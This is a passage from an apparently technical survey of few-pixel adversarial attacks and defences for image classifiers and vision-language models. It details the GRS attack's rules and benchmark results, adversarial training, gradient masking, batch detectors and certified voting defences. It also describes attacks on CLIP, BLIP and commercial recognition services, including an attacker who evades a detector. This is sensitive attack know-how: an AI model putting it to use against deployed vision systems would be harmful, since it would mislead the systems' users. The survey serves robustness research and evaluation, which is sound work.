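On the two CIFAR-10 networks, changing the pixels with the best forecasts helped the attack, but less than a fifth as much as forecast. On the two ImageNet networks, it made the attack worse on average. These images were hard cases because the search had already run for 1,000 steps without flipping them and had presumably used up the easy gains. The forecasts may be better at the start of a search, but a search spends most of its time on hard images like these.

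### The five rules of GRS

GRS keeps k changed pixels and swaps some of them in each step, like Sparse-RS. It uses the gradient to propose the swaps, but not to decide whether to keep them. Its rules are:

1. Keep a swap only if running the classifier shows that the margin has fallen.
2. When choosing new pixels to change, follow the gradient's ranking loosely.
3. When choosing pixels to restore, follow the ranking more closely.
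4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of the gradient, and do not adjust it afterwards.
5. Do not propose the same pixel again until a swap has succeeded.

GRS ranks an unchanged pixel by estimating how far the margin would fall if the pixel took its best colour. Suppose its red, green and blue values are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the margin's slopes in those channels are −0.2, +0.1 and −0.5. More red, less green and more blue would each lower the margin, so the estimated best colour is full red, no green and full blue. The estimated fall is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. This figure may be badly wrong, but choosing the colour requires only the signs of the three slopes. A pixel has eight extreme colours, so a random guess finds the best one 12.5% of the time. Choosing by sign was right in 26 to 36% of cases on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity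 or L2 attacks, and in 15 to 23% on the ImageNet networks.

GRS then converts each forecast to a standard score z, the number of standard deviations above the average, and draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T). The constant T, called the temperature, sets how closely the draw follows the ranking. For new pixels T is 4, so a pixel four standard deviations above the average is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. At a temperature of 1 it would be 55 times as likely. On the L-infinity-trained convolutional networks for ImageNet, a few pixels score so high that a temperature of 2 or less would in effect limit the choice to one to three pixels out of 50,126. As the table shows, the forecasts for the highest-ranked pixels can be badly wrong. In a trial on two of these networks, lowering the temperature from 4 to 1 weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy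 from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

When choosing pixels to restore, GRS uses a temperature of 1. It estimates how much the margin would rise if a changed pixel got its original colour back, and these estimates are often better than those for new pixels. On the four L-infinity-trained ImageNet classifiers, their rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 (1 is a perfect ordering), compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for new pixels.

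The last rule matters because the gradient stays the same until the attack accepts a swap. Without the rule, the attack would keep drawing the same few pixels after they had failed.

Each step of GRS requires one run of the classifier and one gradient calculation, the same as a step of sparse PGD. If a gradient calculation counts as two runs, 10,000 steps take 30,000 runs per image, compared with up to 70,000 for sparse-AutoAttack.

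### Results on CIFAR-10

The evaluation covered 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers in 13 configurations, with the standard network tested at both five and ten changed pixels. The attacker could change up to 20 pixels against the other 11 classifiers. Five of these had been trained against L-infinity attacks, four against L2 attacks and two against few-pixel attacks, which the next section discusses. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps on 1,000 or 2,000 test images that had not been used to choose its settings.

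The standard network had a robust accuracy of 6.0% with five changed pixels and 0.1% with ten. With 20 changed pixels, the five L-infinity-trained networks had robust accuracies of 3.1 to 8.5%, and the four L2-trained networks had 6.4 to 11.8%. Training against faint changes spread over the whole image thus gives some protection against large changes to a few pixels, but changing 20 pixels still makes these networks wrong on about nine images in ten.

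Three networks have results at enough pixel budgets to sketch a robustness curve. The figures come from GRS or from an earlier version of it that performs equally well on CIFAR-10.

| Changed pixels | Standard | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.8% | | |
| 5 | 6.0% | 45.2% | 59.6% |
| 8 | 0.7% | | |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22.5% | 32.1% |
| 15 | | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| 20 | | 4.6% | 6.4% |
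| 30 | | 0.4% | 0.5% |

If images the network already misclassifies count as zero, the median number of pixels that must change to flip the output is at most 3 for the standard network, at most 5 for the L-infinity-trained one and at most 10 for the L2-trained one. Changing about 20 pixels lowers the L2-trained network's accuracy to the level the standard network reaches at 5, so by this comparison L2 training made the network roughly four times as robust.

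### Results on ImageNet

The five ImageNet classifiers were a standard ResNet-50 and four models trained against L-infinity attacks. Three of those four are ResNets, and the other, XCiT-S12, is a type of vision transformer. The table shows each classifier's robust accuracy under GRS on 1,000 images.

| Classifier | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
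| ResNet-18, L-infinity-trained | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained (first) | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained (second) | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT-S12, L-infinity-trained | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

L-infinity training helps much less here than on CIFAR-10. At 20 pixels, the standard ResNet-50 is about level with one of the two L-infinity-trained networks and three points behind the other. The L-infinity-trained networks lead at 50 and 100 pixels, but by a few points at most.

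XCiT-S12 performs far better than the other classifiers at every pixel budget. Its design may partly explain this, but a version of the same design kept only 8.5% on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels changed, no better than several convolutional networks. The evaluation includes no XCiT model without L-infinity training, so it cannot separate the effects of design and training.

### How far the result depends on the attack

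Results for a WideResNet, one of the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks, show how much a published figure can depend on the search. Every row uses the same images and a budget of 20 pixels.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 48.2% |
| PGD₀ | 25.7% |
| σ-zero | 18.8% |
| Sparse PGD, unprojected | 14.2% |
| Sparse PGD, projected | 8.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 5.8% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5.2% |
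| GRS | 3.1% |
| GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together | 2.6% |

The network resists 20-pixel changes on at most 2.6% of images, and a 23,000-step run of the earlier version of GRS lowered that bound to 2.5%. A tester who used only the first attack would conclude that the share was nearly half.

Some of the weaker attacks were not designed for a 20-pixel limit. σ-zero minimises the number of changed channel values and has no pixel budget, so it counted as successful only if its final image differed from the original in 20 pixels or fewer. The attack in *GreedyPixel* (2025) works through the pixels in a fixed order and normally changes hundreds or thousands of them, but the comparison allowed it only the first 20. Their high figures show that they are poor tests at this budget, but they may still be effective attacks in other settings.

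The choice of attack can also change which network ranks as more robust. Two ResNet-18s in the evaluation differ mainly in their training, one against L-infinity attacks and the other against L2 attacks. The L-infinity-trained network has higher robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack (7.6% compared with 4.7%), but the L2-trained network has higher robust accuracy under GRS (6.4% compared with 5.0%). If an image counts as flipped whenever either attack succeeds, the figures are 4.2% and 3.9%, too close to rank the two networks.

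The evaluation has 18 main settings, the 13 on CIFAR-10 and the five ImageNet classifiers at 50 pixels. GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack on eight of them, level on nine and significantly weaker on one, the L2-trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10 it was also 3.7 to 5 times faster than running all three sparse-AutoAttack attacks in full. Sparse-AutoAttack is still useful alongside GRS, because each missed sets of pixels that the other found. On XCiT-S12 with 50 pixels, GRS left 26.4% of images correctly classified, sparse-AutoAttack left 28.4%, and the two together left 23.4%. Both may also have missed other sets that would work.

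### Accepting every step

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested each rule by removing it while keeping the others. Dropping the first rule, so that the attack kept every swap whether or not it lowered the margin, hurt performance by far the most. Sparse PGD also keeps every step, so its better version is a useful comparison.

| Classifier and budget | GRS | GRS keeping every swap | Sparse PGD |
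|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, 5 pixels | 6.0% | 17.5% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained, 20 pixels | 4.6% | 26.1% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained, 20 pixels | 6.4% | 24.4% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet, standard, 50 pixels | 3.3% | 27.3% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, 50 pixels | 26.4% | 43.7% | 30.5% |

The calculation with 50 helpful pixels explains the size of the effect. GRS draws its pixels loosely by design, so most of its proposals are bad, and the margin check filters them out. Without the check, a bad swap can undo several good ones, and the search wanders instead of accumulating helpful pixels.

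The paper presents the result as evidence that sparse PGD goes wrong by accepting every step, but the last column only partly supports this. Sparse PGD does far better than GRS when neither tests its steps, and on the L2-trained network it beats even the full version of GRS. Testing each step is essential when the proposed changes are largely random or the gradient is misleading, but an attack that changes its mask gradually, along a gradient that is at least roughly right, can work without it.

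The gradient contributes less than the check. Removing all use of the gradient from the earlier version of GRS raised robust accuracy by 1.3 to 5.9 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 configurations. Choosing random extreme colours instead of following the gradient's signs accounted for 0.9 to 2.5 points, and drawing pixels with equal probability accounted for 0.5 to 1.3.

### Counts and shares of the image

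The 50-pixel budget is 0.10% of an ImageNet image, about one-twentieth of the 1.95% that the 20-pixel budget allows on CIFAR-10.

Which standard network is more robust depends on whether the changed pixels are measured by number or as a share of the image. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls to 6.0% with five changed pixels, or 0.49% of the image. The standard ImageNet ResNet-50 reaches that level somewhere between 20 and 50 pixels, or between 0.04% and 0.10%. The ImageNet network is therefore four to ten times as robust by number of pixels, but only between a twelfth and a fifth as robust by share of the image. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet network has 1,000 classes instead of ten and makes more mistakes before any attack.

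The argument from spoofing relies on the count, while the share says more about how much of the picture an attack alters. (Shares are also easy to get wrong. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* puts one pixel of a 32 by 32 image at 10.24% of the total, about a hundred times too high.)

Image size also affects the search. There are about 10⁴² ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, and about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 out of 50,176, before considering colours. No attack can sample more than a tiny fraction of either, but the larger space makes it easier for a random search to miss a successful attack. On ImageNet with 50 pixels, GRS left 1.8 to 13.9 percentage points fewer images correctly classified than Sparse-RS.

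### Models trained on images and text

A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify an image by choosing the closest match from a list of short texts, such as "a photo of a dog". The user supplies the list, so the minimum perturbation dimension depends on it too. If the model still labels the image correctly after another text is added, the addition can lower this minimum but never raise it, because the attack has one more wrong label it can produce.

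*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* used budgets of 4, 9 and 16 pixels for the evolutionary attack described in the section on single pixels. ALIGN, which processes images with a convolutional network, was the most vulnerable model. Changing a 4 by 4 block of pixels, 0.019% of the image, succeeded against it 99% of the time. Scattered pixels worked better than blocks on the other three multimodal models, which use vision transformers.

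Besides the difference in training, lower accuracy may help explain why the multimodal models were more vulnerable than the two image-only networks. Before the attack, they labelled only 32 to 70% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 80% for the image-only networks. A model that is often wrong probably has small margins on many of the images it gets right.

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger but more restricted change. The attack alters only the 1,532 pixels (1.04%) of a 384 by 384 image that lie along two thin lines forming an X, and a cap limits how much each pixel's value can change. The test used 300 photographs and a list of 80 everyday objects.

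| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.7% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.7% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 63.7% |

Hu and colleagues computed the changes using one CLIP-style model, then tested the altered images on six models that write captions or answer questions. The share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell by up to 44 percentage points. The attack therefore transfers between models, at least among these, which are several generations old. But 1,532 pixels is a poor estimate of the minimum, since an attack that could choose its pixels and change them fully might need far fewer.

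Zhong and Liu ran a related test on a standard image classifier with 100 ImageNet classes. It shows how much the limit on each channel's change matters when the altered shape is small. A 1,747-pixel pattern shaped like the letter A reduced robust accuracy to 2.0% even when no channel could change by more than 8 levels out of 255. A 208-pixel circle reduced it to 44.2% under the same limit, and to 8.8% when the limit was 64 levels.

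*GreedyPixel* reports that changing at most 50 pixels, with 400 queries, greatly reduced the confidence of several commercial image-recognition services in the correct class, sometimes to zero. A fall in confidence is weaker evidence than a robust accuracy figure, because the correct class may still have the highest score.

Almost any change of wording could count as a changed output for a captioning model, so, as with regression, the pixel count depends on a rule for how large a change matters. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) avoids this problem by targeting a particular caption. It computes a single alteration meant to make BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, produce that caption for any image. The attack changed seven of the 577 patches into which BLIP divides its input, or 1,792 pixels, and succeeded 94 to 96% of the time. The 1,792-pixel figure is not comparable with the budgets of 20 or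 50 pixels above, because producing a chosen caption for any image is a much more demanding goal than flipping one label on one image.

When Parekh scattered the changes over the image instead, similar success required changing 25 to 35% of all pixels, or at least 36,000. That number is a result of the search method rather than the model, since an attack allowed to change any 36,000 pixels could change only the 1,792 in the seven patches.

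## Classifiers trained to withstand few-pixel attacks

CIFAR-10 networks trained against faint or L2-limited changes can still be fooled on about nine images in ten by changing 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu instead trained two ResNet-18 networks on few-pixel attacks. The networks are named after their training methods, sAT and sTRADES. Both resist few-pixel attacks far better than the other CIFAR-10 networks in the GRS evaluation, but how much better depends heavily on the attack. With 20 changed pixels, sAT's robust accuracy is 75.4% under one attack and 34.8% under another.

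### The training loop

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images. For each batch of 128 images, Zhong and Liu run 20 steps of sparse PGD, the gradient attack that adjusts a mask of k pixels, against the current network. They then adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on the altered images. Training goes through the image collection 100 times. Ideally, each batch would contain the most damaging changes possible within the pixel budget, but nobody can compute those, so they use sparse PGD instead.

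Zhong and Liu made three adjustments to the attack for training, and tested each on sTRADES by measuring robust accuracy at 20 pixels under their ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack. The method was sensitive to all three, and most of all to the pixel budget. Training with 20 pixels, the same number as in the test, gave 34.0%, while training with 120 gave 61.7% and training with 200 gave 55.5%. They also chose at random, for each batch, between the projected and unprojected versions of sparse PGD. Using only one version gave about 40%. The third adjustment was to wait for ten steps without a change in the mask, instead of three, before drawing new random scores, which raised robust accuracy by another ten points.

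The two networks differ in the quantity that training minimises. For sAT it is the ordinary classification error on the altered image. For sTRADES it is

error on the original image + β · KL(prediction for original, prediction for altered image).

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. If the network gives an original photograph of a cat a 60% probability of being a cat, sAT still pushes the altered version's probability towards 100%, while the second term of sTRADES pushes it towards 60%.

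sTRADES comes out ahead on both accuracy and robustness. It labels 89.8% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 84.5% for sAT and 93.9% for an ordinary network, and its robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack is 61.7%, compared with 36.2% for sAT and 0.0% for the ordinary network. Training took 5 hours 16 minutes for sAT and 5 hours 30 minutes for sTRADES on one graphics processor. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT took 325 hours, nearly two weeks.

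### Why the training is unstable

Most of the training time goes into the 20 attack steps per batch. When Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) used a single step instead, robust accuracy fell to 31.0% for sTRADES and 0.0% for sAT (*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*).

In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to withstand the weak attack used in training but no stronger one. One of the failed sAT networks correctly labelled 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. The attack probably raised accuracy because it uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the changed pixels can reveal the label.

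In training against L2 or L-infinity attacks, catastrophic overfitting arises because the one-step changes are the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this was also true for few-pixel attacks by scaling the changes down. At every size they tried, the failed network still labelled at least 69% of images correctly, although sparse-AutoAttack fooled it on all of them. The one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels, which hardly overlapped with those chosen by the stronger attack. Training with a larger pixel budget increases the overlap, which helps explain why 120 pixels works better than 20. In one-step sAT training, however, a larger budget also cut accuracy on unaltered images to 32.5%.

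Zhong and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the shape of the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. A small adjustment to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging one. The altered images then change abruptly, and so does the direction in which training pushes the weights. For two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, with most damaging perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, they prove that

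‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. As the two settings approach each other, the first term shrinks to nothing, but the second need not. With a budget of 120 pixels, or 360 channel values, δ₁ and δ₂ can differ by a total of 720, if they change entirely different pixels by the full range. For a standard L-infinity attack the total is at most about 193.

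This is only an upper bound, so the loss could be rougher but need not be. Measurements suggest that it is. Even with a budget of one pixel, the loss curved more sharply than under the other norms, and the gradients produced by a weak and a strong attack differed thousands of times more. However, the few-pixel network in this comparison was trained with the one-step method that fails, so some of the roughness may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

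Even with twenty attack steps, sAT needs a safeguard during training that stops the attack on an image as soon as the network mislabels it. Without this safeguard, training at 120 pixels diverged, and training at 40 pixels overfitted catastrophically.

Zhong and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a loss that includes both unaltered and altered images. The second is soft labels, which spread probability across several classes instead of assigning it all to one. They compute these labels from a running average of the network's earlier predictions. In one-step sAT, the mixed loss alone raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to only 2.6%, while soft labels alone raised it to 29.3%. sTRADES already contains a form of both, which is probably why it remains more robust under one-step training.

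Adding the running average and some random pixel noise to one-step sTRADES gave 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training, slightly more than the original sTRADES achieved in five and a half hours. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.8% to 82.5%. The same method reached 78.6% robust accuracy on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so the choice of network may matter as much as the number of attack steps.

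### Gradient masking

The GRS evaluation in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran the same set of attacks on sAT and sTRADES, using 2,000 test images and a budget of 20 pixels.

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Sparse PGD, projected | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Sparse PGD, unprojected | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
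| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together | 31.9% | 56.3% |

The first five attacks rely on the gradient to choose which pixels to change. On sAT, each of them leaves more than twice as many images unflipped as Sparse-RS or GRS does. Sparse-RS ignores the gradient, and GRS tests every swap the gradient suggests.

A gap like this usually indicates gradient masking, where changes that would flip the label exist but the gradient does not lead an attacker to them. On these two networks the gradient is misleading. In the single-pixel trials described in the previous section, the pixels it ranked as most useful tended to be less useful than the others. Extreme colours chosen by the gradient's signs lowered the margin 10 to 16% less often than random ones. On the nine networks trained against L2 or L-infinity attacks, colours chosen this way worked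 1.3 to 3 times as often as random ones. When GRS kept every swap without testing it, sTRADES had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, so the attack had almost no effect.

This outcome is unsurprising because sparse PGD supplies all the altered images used in training. A network can reduce its error on them either by becoming harder to fool or by changing so that 20 steps of sparse PGD no longer find the damaging pixels, and the loss is the same in both cases.

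sAT and sTRADES seem to have done some of each. Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients, so a misleading gradient cannot explain why it flips every image on an ordinary network but leaves 61.4% standing on sTRADES. For sAT, someone who tested only with projected sparse PGD would report 75.4%, and at least 43 points of that are an illusion, because the attacks together bring the figure down to 31.9%.

An earlier attempt came closer to pure masking. Zhong and Liu also trained a network with an sTRADES-type objective but used PGD₀ as the training attack. Its robust accuracy was 61.1% under PGD₀ but 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack.

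The one-step network with soft labels had a robust accuracy of 67.2% under projected sparse PGD and 65.4% under Sparse-RS. This gap of about two points is much smaller than the gap of more than 20 for the original sTRADES. A smoother loss may therefore make the gradient a more reliable guide for attacks as well as making training more stable, although nobody has reported GRS results for this network.

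GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, partly because it uses the gradient, even though every measurement of single changes suggests that using the gradient should weaken the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* leaves this as an open question.

### Blocks of pixels and other attacks

Zhong and Liu also tested their networks against changes confined to small square blocks, where pixels could take any colour. They present the results as evidence that training on scattered pixels protects less well against an unfamiliar kind of change. But two 10 by 10 blocks contain at most 200 pixels, so the results can be compared with those for scattered pixels under a 200-pixel budget.

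| Network | Scattered pixels | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 61.7% (20 pixels) | 46.7% (two 3 by 3 blocks, 18 pixels) |
| sAT, 100-class ImageNet | 61.2% (200 pixels) | 10.0% (two 10 by 10 blocks, 200 pixels) |

An attack that can place its pixels anywhere can also place them in blocks, so the best such attack must succeed at least as often as a block attack. The ImageNet network's robust accuracy at 200 pixels is therefore at most 10.0%, and the published figure of 61.2% is about six times that limit. The ordinary network scored 4.0% on the same blocks. For sTRADES, assuming that both tests used the same network, the limit at 20 pixels is about 47%, which is lower than the robust accuracy found by combining GRS and sparse-AutoAttack. The block results also put the median number of pixels needed to fool sTRADES at 18 or less, if images it already mislabels count as zero, while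 the scattered attacks alone would suggest a median above 20.

The block attack has a much easier search because there are only about 400,000 ways to place two 3 by 3 blocks on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 10⁴² ways to choose 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu also used a much smaller colour step size for blocks than for scattered pixels. On sTRADES, with a single 5 by 5 block, using the larger step size weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 26.7% to 58.1%. They had chosen the larger step size on an L1-trained network, so some of sparse PGD's weakness with scattered pixels on sTRADES may come from a poorly chosen step size and not from the gradient.

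Training a classifier on block perturbations makes it more resistant to block attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained on 3 by 3 blocks kept 72.3% accuracy in the two-block test, but this result doesn't show how it would perform against attacks that search more effectively.

Protection against few-pixel changes carries over poorly to faint changes across the whole image. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, classifiers trained to withstand few-pixel attacks ranked low in L-infinity robustness.

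### Detecting altered images

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect the attack. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely the features that the classifier computes just before its final scores are spread across the batch, and how they shift when a little random noise is added to each image. To judge whether a difference between the two sets is significant, it shuffles their images together many times and recomputes the difference for each random split. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds about 95% of the shuffled ones, which keeps false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

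The detector caught essentially every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. Zhou and colleagues then tested an attacker that knew about the detector and looked for changes that fooled the classifier while keeping the detector's measurements close to those of clean images. The detection rate fell to 82% for batches of ten but stayed at 99.8% for batches of 20.

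They also tested the detector on images altered by sparse PGD. This is a weaker test of security because standard sparse PGD is designed only to make the classifier wrong, not to avoid detection. The results for the informed attacker do not establish whether the detector would withstand an informed few-pixel attack, since that attacker spread faint changes over the whole image. A few-pixel attacker who knew of the detector would have fewer pixels to adjust but could change each one much more, and could choose among many different sets of pixels that flip the label.

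The detector is also much less sensitive when most of the batch is clean. With 20 altered images in a batch of 50, it raised an alarm 90% of the time, and with ten, 35%. A single altered image among 49 clean ones would presumably almost always go unnoticed. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so the defender still has to find the altered images. Harmless changes, such as a shift in the kind of photographs users send, can also trigger an alarm.

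Adding a detector does not alter the classifier, so the minimum number of pixels that must change to flip each image's label stays the same. One could also define a minimum for the classifier and detector together, as the fewest pixels that flip the label without raising an alarm. This combined minimum can never be lower than the classifier's own, but with a batch detector it has no fixed value for a given image, because the alarm depends on the other images in the batch.

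## Proving a minimum count by voting over partly hidden images

The attacks in the previous sections give only upper bounds on the count, while a certificate gives a lower bound. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtained certificates by having a network label thousands of copies of an image, each with most of its pixels hidden, instead of labelling the whole image once. The class with the most votes wins. An attacker who alters a few pixels cannot influence most of the votes, because most copies contain none of the altered pixels.

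### Hiding pixels

Each copy keeps k randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest. (In this section, k is not the attacker's budget.) For MNIST digits, one of the best settings keeps 45 of the 784 pixels, about 6%. Levine and Feizi train a network, the base classifier, on such copies, so it learns to guess a digit from a few visible pixels.

The network has to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore describe each pixel of a greyscale image with two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s. Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real shade can produce. Colour pixels get six numbers, two for each colour channel. Filling hidden pixels with the average colour of the training images worked almost as well.

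### How many votes an attacker can reach

Suppose an image has five pixels, and each copy shows two and hides the other three. There are ten possible copies, and each pixel is visible in four of them. If the classifier labels all ten copies "cat", an attacker who alters one pixel can change at most four of those votes, so "cat" still wins by at least six to four. An attacker who alters two pixels can change up to seven votes, so the guarantee no longer holds.

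In general, an image with d pixels has C(d, k) possible copies, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. If the attacker alters r pixels, C(d − r, k) of the copies contain none of them. Those copies are identical before and after the attack, so the network gives them the same labels. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

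which is the probability that a random copy contains at least one altered pixel.

For an MNIST digit with 45 kept pixels and eight altered ones, the fraction is 739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777, or about 0.62, so Δ is about 0.38. A class with more than half the votes always wins, so the label is safe if the winning class has more than 0.5 + 0.38, or 88%, of the votes.

If 90% of the partly hidden copies of a digit vote for 7, changing up to eight pixels cannot alter the result, so the minimum perturbation dimension is at least 9. Guaranteeing the result against nine changed pixels would require 91.4% of the votes.

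The bound holds for any network and any new pixel values, because it assumes the worst case, in which every copy with an altered pixel switches to the wrong class. This assumption also limits the size of the certificate. With 45 kept pixels, Δ passes 0.5 when the attacker alters 12 pixels, so even a unanimous vote certifies only 11.

### Estimating the vote

There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 pixels out of 784, too many to count every vote, so Levine and Feizi use samples. They use 1,000 random copies to find the leading class, then 10,000 new ones to estimate its share of the vote. Reusing the first copies would overestimate the share of a class that came first partly by luck.

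From the second sample, Levine and Feizi compute a 95% confidence lower bound on the true share and use it in place of the observed share. In the example with eight altered pixels, about 8,840 of the 10,000 copies must then vote for the winner, instead of 8,780. For any one image, the chance that the bound is higher than the true share is at most 5%, so a few of the certificates in a large test set could be wrong. More copies allow greater confidence. The median certificates for MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same when Levine and Feizi used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.

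The certificate applies to the result of the full vote. In practice, the classifier also has to estimate that result from a sample, and it abstains when the leading classes are too close to separate. It abstained on 0.45% of the MNIST digits when 45 pixels were left visible.

### Certified counts on three image collections

The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the largest number of pixels for which at least half of all test images are both correctly labelled and certified.

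| Images | Kept pixels | Accuracy before attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

Keeping more pixels makes the votes more accurate, but it also puts the altered pixels into more of the copies. On MNIST, accuracy keeps rising up to 100 kept pixels, while the median certificate peaks at 40 to 45 kept pixels. With 100 kept pixels, even a unanimous vote could certify robustness to only five altered pixels.

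The ImageNet medians are low partly because the voting classifier mislabels many images. At 1,000 kept pixels, it correctly labels 61% of the 400 test images, so the median over all the images reaches 16 only if about four in five of the correctly labelled ones have a certificate of at least 16. Among the correctly labelled images alone, the median is 33.

Hiding pixels works much better than scrambling them. A method that Guang-He Lee and colleagues published in the same year replaces most pixels with random values, so the network gets no indication of which ones are original. Its median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi calculated that, for ImageNet-sized images, a copy with hidden pixels can carry more than twice as much information as a scrambled copy that keeps about the same number of original values.

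The certificates might grow if the base classifier generalised better. On CIFAR-10 with 75 kept pixels, it correctly labelled 99.3% of copies of training images but only 74.1% of copies of test images. This gap surprised Levine and Feizi, because the network almost never sees the same copy twice. A larger network narrowed it only slightly.

They also attacked the MNIST voting classifier with the pointwise attack from the section on handwritten digits. The median on 275 digits was 31 altered pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. Together, the certificate and the attack put the median count for the voting classifier roughly between 9 and 31. A wide range is expected because the certificate assumes that an altered pixel flips the vote of every copy in which it appears, while real changes probably flip only some of them.

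### The lead over the runner-up

Requiring more than half the votes is stricter than necessary. Suppose the winner has 78% of the votes and the runner-up 4%, with the rest spread over other classes. On MNIST with 45 pixels kept, the majority rule certifies the label against changes to five pixels. But an attack has to close a gap of 74 points, and each point that moves from the winner to the runner-up closes it by two. The label is safe as long as Δ is below 0.37, which allows seven altered pixels.

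Levine and Feizi stated this rule but did not use it in their experiments, partly because it requires reliable estimates for every class at once. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a better method for these estimates in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. With the same number of kept pixels, the share of test images certified for five altered pixels rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. Jia, Wang and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and 99.9% confidence.

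Their formula is also slightly tighter because they round their estimates to account for the fact that a true vote share must be a whole number of copies divided by C(d, k). Since C(d, k) is so large, this made a negligible difference. More importantly, Jia and colleagues proved that the rule cannot be improved using the vote shares alone, because for any larger number of altered pixels, the winning label would lose or tie under some base classifier with the same vote shares. A larger certificate therefore needs more decisive votes or some knowledge of the particular network.

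The new estimates help more when each copy keeps very few pixels. If copies of a CIFAR-10 image keep 15 pixels, the chance that a copy contains at least one of ten altered pixels is about 14%. The majority rule then requires 64% of the votes, while the other rule requires a lead of 28 points, which a class can have with less than half the votes. With 15 kept pixels, the median certificate was 10, compared with 7 under the original method, but accuracy before any attack was only 64.7%.

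Jia and colleagues also extended the certificates to classifiers that return several likely labels. For 69.2% of ImageNet images, they proved that the correct class stays among the top three when five pixels change.

### Giving each pixel to one voter

With random copies, one pixel can affect many votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this with feature partition aggregation. They divide the pixels into non-overlapping groups and train a small network on each, so each altered pixel can change at most one vote.

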